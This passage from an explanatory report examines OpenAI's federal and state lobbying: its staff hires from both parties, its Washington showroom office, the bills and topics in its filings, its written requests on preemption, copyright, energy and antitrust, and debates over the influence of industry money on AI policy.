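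Some of the Washington jobs don't involve federal policy. OpenAI's *State Government Affairs Lead (Northeast Region)* (2026) advertised a role based in Washington that deals with the states. In September 2026 the company announced that Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, would oversee its policy work across the Northeast. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, now the Senate minority leader, and *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (Yauch-Lewis, 2026) calls her a lobbyist in its headline. She may be one under state law, but the job as Axios describes it wouldn't put her on a federal filing. The senator's former office does have a documented link to OpenAI's federal lobbying, through Babin at Akin Gump.

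Other public records can show meetings that lobbying reports don't. After a 30-minute meeting with the Copyright Office on 28 May 2024, OpenAI had to submit a letter, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024). The letter gives the date and names the participants on both sides, which is far more detail than a quarterly report would give. Park attended with Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content. Rubin was not among the in-house lobbyists at the end of 2025, and one meeting would not have made him a lobbyist.

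### Hires from the Biden administration and from Republican offices

In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's tracker of more than 100 senior Biden officials who have joined the AI industry listed 22 at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company. Anthropic had 14, Meta nine and Palantir, a defence and data contractor, three. The OpenAI count includes people who worked in the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments and the White House, regardless of their current role at the company.

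Many of the 22 don't lobby. OpenAI had only four in-house lobbyists at the end of 2025, so at least 18 of the 22 had other jobs. According to the group, Katrina Mulligan, a former Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on national security policy. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz came from the Commerce Department office that manages federal funding for chip manufacturing.

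The group opposes such hiring and openly wants a future Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior posts, especially those dealing with AI policy or procurement. That aim doesn't make the count wrong, and the group invites corrections to its tracker. But a list of Biden officials leaves out everyone OpenAI has hired from Republican offices, so it can't show whether the company favours Democrats.

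Rimkunas and Dorn are not the only OpenAI hires with Republican ties. Erin Hodges, the company's head of reindustrialization, was a senior adviser to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, according to the speaker notes for OpenAI's *The Infrastructure Race*. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who runs policy in the Southeast and joined in the same round of state hires as Schumer, once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, would lead a new team working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance.

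No one has published a comparable count of Republican hires, so the overall balance is unclear, but the known names suggest a division of labour. Former Biden officials are prominent in national security and industrial policy, while two of the four in-house federal lobbyists worked for a Republican senator and the best-paid outside firm's lobbyists include a former Pence aide.

### The office and the Workshop

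OpenAI's Washington staff used to work out of a shared WeWork office. In July 2025 the company told Semafor that it would open its first office in the city. *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a combined policy hub and showroom, called "The Workshop", where policymakers, teachers and nonprofits could get training and sometimes see products early. Lehane said of the idea that "our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist".

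The office opened in mid-May 2026 in the Gallup Building at 901 F Street NW. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article that draws on the Washington Business Journal, reports that it occupies about 14,500 square feet on the fifth floor. Most of the space is for meeting rooms, events and demonstration stations, with a small area of standing desks.

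OpenAI's newsletter *Intelligence as a Utility*, which announced the opening, lists elected officials, regulators, civil servants, educators, workers and nonprofits among the intended visitors. The first outside visitors were high school students planning to apply to college, and sessions for older adults and veterans followed that week. Few such visitors would appear in a lobbying report. Even a demonstration for a congressional aide counts as a lobbying contact only if OpenAI's staff also raise a federal matter that the Act covers, such as a bill.

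OpenAI also wants to sell to the government, and its Washington office was meant to help win government customers as well as shape regulation. Park was to run the office with Joe Larson, who was leaving the defence technology company Anduril. OpenAI's *Enablement Lead, Government* advertises a Washington job running workshops on using ChatGPT and AI agents in government work, with sustained usage as one measure of success. Samp, the DLA Piper lobbyist, told the Financial Times that the US government was "a gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

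This mixture makes the office's effect on the lobbying figures hard to judge. In the quarter when it opened, OpenAI's lobbying spending, excluding outside fees, rose from $690,000 to $870,000. The new office could account for much of that rise if OpenAI reports its full cost, but less if it reports only the share spent on lobbying. New hires could explain the increase just as well.

Congressional offices can also be OpenAI customers. When a House office pays for ChatGPT out of its official budget, the expense should appear in the House's Statement of Disbursements, a quarterly public record of spending by members, committees and other House offices. The statement doesn't show what staff use ChatGPT for, and it leaves out free accounts and Senate purchases.

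## What OpenAI's lobbying sought, and what can be said of its effect

Lobbying filings show which bills and subjects OpenAI's lobbyists raised, but not what they asked for. The company's letters and submissions to the government provide much of that information. It is harder to tell whether the requests worked, because other companies made many of the same ones and some officials already agreed with them.

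### From named bills to broad topics

The early filings name specific bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from DLA Piper's work for the company, and OpenAI's filings for late 2024 added two more, the last two in this table.

| Bill | Chamber | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Senate | Set transparency and risk-assessment duties for higher-risk AI systems |
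| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Senate | Ban deceptive AI-generated media about candidates for federal office |
| CREATE AI Act | Senate | Give researchers a shared national supply of computing power and data |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | House | Make federal agencies follow the government's own AI risk framework |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | House | Create a federal centre for research on AI reliability |
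| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate | Give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, a basis in law |

None of the six bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. OpenAI publicly endorsed two of them, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, in July 2024. The filings don't show whether it supported or opposed the other four. Most of the six dealt with the government's own research, testing or use of AI. Only the accountability and election bills would mainly have set binding rules for private parties.

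OpenAI named no bills in its report for the fourth quarter of 2025. Its reports for the first three quarters of that year would show when it stopped doing so. The topics for 2026 are no more specific. For the second quarter, Axios lists copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy.

OpenAI had positions on pending bills in late 2025. In an October submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lehane (2025) wrote that the company had endorsed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to shorten environmental reviews. The bill doesn't appear in OpenAI's lobbying report for the same quarter.

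The submission also sought tax credits and faster energy permits, but the company used no issue code for taxes, energy or the environment that quarter. Its filing may still be complete, because under the LDA a reply to a published call for public comment is not a lobbying contact if it is sent to the official named in the notice.

### What OpenAI asked for in writing

OpenAI set out its main requests on state laws, testing and copyright in March 2025, when the White House science office invited comments on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. The company wanted federal action to override state laws, which is known as preemption. It proposed that AI developers voluntarily work with the federal government on testing and national security in return for relief from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. OpenAI argued that a growing number of state bills could slow American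 developers and help China.

The company made the same argument about copyright. It asked the government to preserve developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It said the United States would lose its lead if Chinese developers could use such material freely and American ones could not.

The lobbying reports list copyright by name, so the disclosed topic closely matches what OpenAI asked for. OpenAI faces organised opposition on the issue. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and its chairman, Mitch Glazier, said he had told the White House and Congress that weaker protection would give American intellectual property away. He also described a "grand evolution within the administration" on the industry's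 issues between May and December. Glazier has an interest in reporting progress to his members, but if he is right, the administration moved away from OpenAI on copyright during the months when the company's lobbying spending was rising fastest.

Energy and data centres take up most of the October 2025 submission. Lehane asked the government to set a target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, nearly double the 51 gigawatts that he said the country added in 2024. China, by his figures, had added 429. To reach the target he proposed:

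- extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server production, grid equipment and the chip supply chain
- grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials
- quicker grid connections for large electricity users that can cut their demand at peak times
- faster permits under the Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act, with a standard process for data centre campuses that use advanced cooling

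Several of these would help OpenAI directly. The company was planning nearly seven gigawatts of data centre capacity, and Lehane wrote that its sites were designed to use less grid power at peak demand. Others, such as the tax credit for grid equipment, would help OpenAI only indirectly and benefit many other firms.

OpenAI can also pursue these aims through the Data Center Coalition, a trade group it belongs to. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the coalition hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centres in 2025. The coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios.

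In May 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff with which the government could run advanced AI models. Lehane (2026) made the request in a letter to the four party leaders in the House and Senate, and compared the supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the national stockpile of crude oil. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could use OpenAI's o3 model for national security work because the laboratory already had a suitable supercomputer.

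The letter doesn't name a bill or request a specific sum. It asks Congress and the administration to work out a solution together and go beyond a one-time funding request. The national security argument may be sound, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in it, since a government with more computing capacity could buy more of the company's services.

### Antitrust and federal testing in 2026

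Antitrust became a lobbying subject for AI companies in 2026. Antitrust law limits agreements between rivals, so companies that wanted to slow AI development together could need an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies wanted to protect their position against competitors.

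The companies were also asking for safety regulation, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that believes development should slow down might want rules for everyone and, until they arrive, permission to agree on limits with its rivals. Both requests would also suit an established company that wanted to make it harder for newcomers to compete.

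*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

OpenAI's part is less clear. Lehane said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Those talks would give OpenAI a reason to want legal protection, but they don't prove that it asked for any. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) connects antitrust to the third-quarter filings, though the headline refers to AI labs in general. The specific-issues entries in OpenAI's report for that quarter would show whether it listed antitrust.

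In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement for federal testing, with benefits for those that joined. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, reported that by mid-2026 the two companies were lobbying on a shared agenda as the administration prepared its framework for evaluating the most advanced models, due by 1 August. They wanted to make sure that competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI business would have to comply too.

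### Did OpenAI get its way on preemption?

Preemption of state AI laws is the best case for testing OpenAI's influence, because the company made its request in writing in March 2025 and the government later acted on the same subject. Senator Ted Cruz then backed a provision to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip it from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that Tanglis and O'Grady describe as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and used federal funding to pressure the states.

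OpenAI plausibly had some influence on the order. The company had asked the White House for relief from state laws nine months earlier, and Lehane had reportedly visited the White House that March to discuss OpenAI's priorities. The company's lobbyists also contacted the White House Office in the quarter when Trump signed the order, although the lobbying report for that quarter doesn't list state laws or preemption among the topics.

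But other companies asked for the same thing. Google had called for a single federal framework in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes nearly a year of pressure on Congress from the whole technology lobby. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also campaigned for preemption, arguably had better access than OpenAI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen advised Trump, and the firm more than tripled its spending on outside lobbyists in 2025, to $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government.

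Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI submitted its comments. He already wanted less AI regulation, so he might have acted against state laws without hearing from OpenAI.

The order also differs from the deal OpenAI had proposed, which was relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation on testing. The order targeted state laws without that exchange, so if OpenAI was the source of the idea, the White House took only part of it.

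The same campaign did not succeed in Congress. OpenAI's lobbying failed badly in the Senate five months before the executive order, which makes it harder to credit the lobbying with the order. By spring 2026, Politico was describing the industry's push for federal legislation as "foundering".

Isolating OpenAI's contribution would require evidence from inside the government, such as drafts, emails or testimony from the officials who wrote the order. Matching passages in OpenAI's submissions and government documents would help, but the government might not credit text it copied. OpenAI's October 2025 submission permits the government to reuse its contents "without attribution".

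### "Reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states whose laws it had wanted Washington to override. Lehane told Politico that the company was encouraging large states to pass matching AI safety laws and so create a national standard in practice. He called this "reverse federalism". His model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one of its own.

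The change is only a partial reversal. OpenAI gave up the idea that the rules had to come from the federal government. But its main complaint in 2025 was that developers would face many conflicting state laws, and matching state laws would largely solve that problem.

California and New York passed laws in late 2025 that require developers of advanced AI to be more transparent and to report to the state. Politico reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input and that the laws largely reflect the company's preferences, adding little new legal liability and no massive fines. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed a similar bill in Illinois that also required outside audits.

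The evidence of OpenAI's influence is stronger for the state laws than for the federal order, because the company and one of its main critics largely agree that it had an effect. Lehane said the company had particular success in working through the governors of California and New York. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said OpenAI had worked to weaken California's law and had weakened New York's by pressing its governor to follow California's approach. Calvin is not sympathetic to OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the California law.

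Both have reasons to exaggerate, so their agreement doesn't settle the matter. A lobbyist benefits from a reputation for getting results, and a campaigner can blame a powerful company for a law that falls short. A spokesperson for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denied that any one group had engineered his decisions. Newsom also had his own reason to be cautious, since AI companies are important to California's economy.

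OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois legislation suggests that it does not always want the weakest rules available. Calvin had expected the company to push for a law without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the endorsement might be a "deliberate reset" after earlier tactics had failed.

### Does industry money crowd out the public?

Public Citizen argues that corporate lobbyists have overwhelmed everyone else in the debate over AI. For its study, Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying disclosures from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They counted a person as an AI lobbyist in a given year if any of that person's filings that year mentioned one of these terms. By that measure, the number of AI lobbyists rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists.

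They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who worked for five companies counted five times. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients made up the rest. That imbalance is the best evidence for Public Citizen's argument, because members of Congress and their staff have limited time and most of the lobbyists who approach them about AI work for businesses.

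The method measures how many people lobby on AI, but not how hard they work on it or what they want. A hospital lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. The corporate count includes both OpenAI's lobbyists and record-industry lobbyists who want stricter copyright rules for AI. The search also misses some relevant work. Tanglis and O’Grady point out that a filing might list only "energy infrastructure" when the lobbyist was discussing data centres.

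The study offers little evidence about OpenAI. The company doesn't appear in the study's table of the clients with the most AI lobbyists, which ranges from the US Chamber of Commerce, with 91, down to clients with 28.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had passed no major AI regulation by early 2026, but it had also refused to block state laws, which much of the industry badly wanted it to do. Its inaction was at best a partial victory for AI companies, which were spared new federal rules but still faced dozens of state ones.

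The Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that election spending helps decide who can run a viable campaign and what the winners support, and that lobbying keeps up the pressure once they are in office. It says the AI industry courted the incoming Trump administration with donations, gained influence over policy in return, and then turned to the 2026 congressional elections. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. OpenAI has asked for faster permits to build such centres.

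That contrast supports the group's view that industry priorities can differ sharply from public opinion, although people may object to a data centre nearby and still favour more construction elsewhere. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows that heavy lobbying can fail when a proposal is unpopular enough. The vote doesn't refute the group's argument about elections, because the industry spent money in 2026 to change who sits in Congress.

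Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight, and OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois is hard to reconcile with a demand for no regulation.

OpenAI describes its role differently. Lehane told Politico that government has "a really important role to play" and that its involvement gives the public confidence in the technology. In June 2026 Altman denied that the company was running a "massive lobbying campaign". OpenAI spent far less on federal lobbying than Meta or Google, but the federal figures can leave out state lobbying, where Lehane said the company was spending more of its time.

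A more modest defence is that a company in OpenAI's position has little choice but to lobby. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Digi.no reports that lobbyists and political experts quoted in the Financial Times attribute the industry's rising spending to a growing number of political fights and a more permanent presence in Washington. Congress would still hear from the record companies on copyright, for example, if OpenAI stayed out of the debate.

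This explains why OpenAI lobbies, and probably much of the growth in its spending. It doesn't justify any particular request, and needing to lobby doesn't guarantee success. In the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's lobbying spending reached a new high, the government delayed the release of the company's latest model, according to Axios.
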